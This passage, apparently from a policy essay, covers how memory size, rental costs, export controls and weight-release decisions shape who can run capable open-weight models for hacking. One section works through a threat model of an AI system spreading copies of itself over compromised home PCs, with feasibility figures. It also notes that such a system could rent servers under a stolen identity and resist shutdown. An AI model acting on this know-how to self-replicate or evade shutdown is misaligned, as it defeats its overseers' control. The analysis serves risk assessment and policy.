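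If small models gain reasoning but not rare facts or long-task skills, how much they help an attacker would depend on the attacker's own skill. A competent attacker would work faster with a small model, because they could choose the target, supply the missing facts and correct the model's mistakes. A beginner would benefit less because they would need the model to do all three. In biology, a beginner's main obstacles might still be a lack of facts and laboratory skills.

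### Copies on scattered devices

The model's memory footprint matters more than the lag if an AI system tries to run copies of itself. A criminal can use any small model with the right skill, but the system would need enough memory for its own weights, unless it trained a smaller successor, which would be a different model and might behave differently.

A frontier-sized model would be hard to spread over home computers. At 4 bits, Kimi K3 needs 47 gaming cards with 32 GB each, and every token has to pass through all of them in turn. Each PC would send the next one only about 14 KB per token, so bandwidth would not be the problem. But if each transfer took 30 milliseconds, a typical delay between homes on the internet, one token would take 1.4 seconds. If each PC were online 95% of the time, all 47 would be online at once only 9% of the time. Spare machines would fix the downtime but would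 require breaking into more computers.

There are also few such machines. A million PCs like those in Steam's November 2025 survey would include about 6,000 with a 32 GB card, enough for some 125 copies of K3 if the system controlled every one. A 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts could run from ordinary memory on the 37% of PCs with 32 GB, so the same million PCs could hold up to 370,000 copies. The danger from scattered copies so depends on how capable models of that size become.

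On the fast trajectory, self-spreading copies of models small enough for consumer devices could match the February 2026 frontier in hacking by late 2027, and shutting them down would mean cleaning up hundreds of thousands of private computers. On the slow trajectory, capable copies would need servers until about 2030, and the servers' owners could notice the electricity bill and switch them off. If long tasks continue to need large models, small copies might spread but lose track of complicated plans, including plans for spreading further.

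### Renting instead of owning

Memory requirements keep most current frontier models in data centers, but that alone doesn't prevent dangerous use. A data center can belong to a developer that monitors how people use its model or to a cloud company that rents machines to anyone who pays, and an open-weight model runs equally well in both.

Renting a model is cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A 512 GB Mac Studio, which could hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, costs $22,299 at late-2026 prices, or about as much as 485 of the GLM-5.2 runs. An attacker therefore has little financial reason to wait for a model that fits at home, but does have a privacy reason, because a company that hosts a model can read what its customers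 type.

An attacker who wants privacy can rent a bare server or buy one. GLM-5.3 needs 372 GB at 4 bits, while larger open models, from Amazon Ergo to Kimi K3, need roughly 600 GB to 1.5 TB. At the average contract price of late 2026, enough ordinary memory for GLM-5.3 costs about $5,700, and enough for the larger models costs $9,000 to $23,000. A machine with data-center GPUs costs far more but runs the models much faster, and a group can rent one for a week.

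The memory limit still rules out some uses. Malware can't carry a 372 GB model onto an ordinary victim's laptop, and someone acting on impulse is unlikely to rent a server. Renting one also leaves a payment record. For a state, a company or an organised criminal group, however, the important date is when the weights are released, not when they fit on a laptop.

### Chip controls, releases and cloud customers

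Export controls on AI chips can slow training and make it harder to run many copies of a model at once, but they are poorly suited to stopping someone from running one copy, which takes a single server. Smugglers also get around them. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Toner said that there had been very little agreement on what the controls were for. Given how much memory the models need, limiting the scale of use is a reasonable goal for the controls, but keeping a released model away from a particular group is not.

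Extending controls to consumer hardware would be much more intrusive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* observes that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military force, and was enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Memory is a comparable bottleneck while a dangerous model needs a terabyte of it, but once 24 GB is enough, controlling memory would mean controlling parts found in ordinary gaming PCs.

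Decisions about releasing weights matter more, because memory limits who can run a model only after its weights are released. A developer can't treat a model's size as a safeguard, and should assume that companies and criminal groups will run the model without its restrictions within days, and that others will use it to train smaller ones. Testing before release would need to include the model with its refusals removed, since AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open models.

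Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Epoch AI was ranking it as an open-weight model nine weeks after the announcement. If the weights were out by then, the delay gave defenders at most nine weeks.

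Governments have done little about such releases. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open ones. The same article describes a disagreement over whether the framework should include them. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says open models help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

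Cloud companies could check who rents large amounts of GPU memory, but they would learn less than a company that serves a model. The owner of a bare server sees a name, a payment and the hours of use, so a criminal running GLM-5.3 looks like any other customer running it. A threshold set to catch only large training runs would miss a single server. Identity checks would work better against an AI system trying to rent machines for itself, because it has no legal identity and would have to steal one or recruit a person. Shutting servers down quickly after a report of abuse would help in both cases.

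For hacking skill at the level of early 2026, checks on servers would become much less effective by late 2027 if the model size needed falls fast, and around 2030 if it falls slowly. This period starts over with each new frontier capability, so the checks would still cover the newest models after the older ones had moved to home computers.
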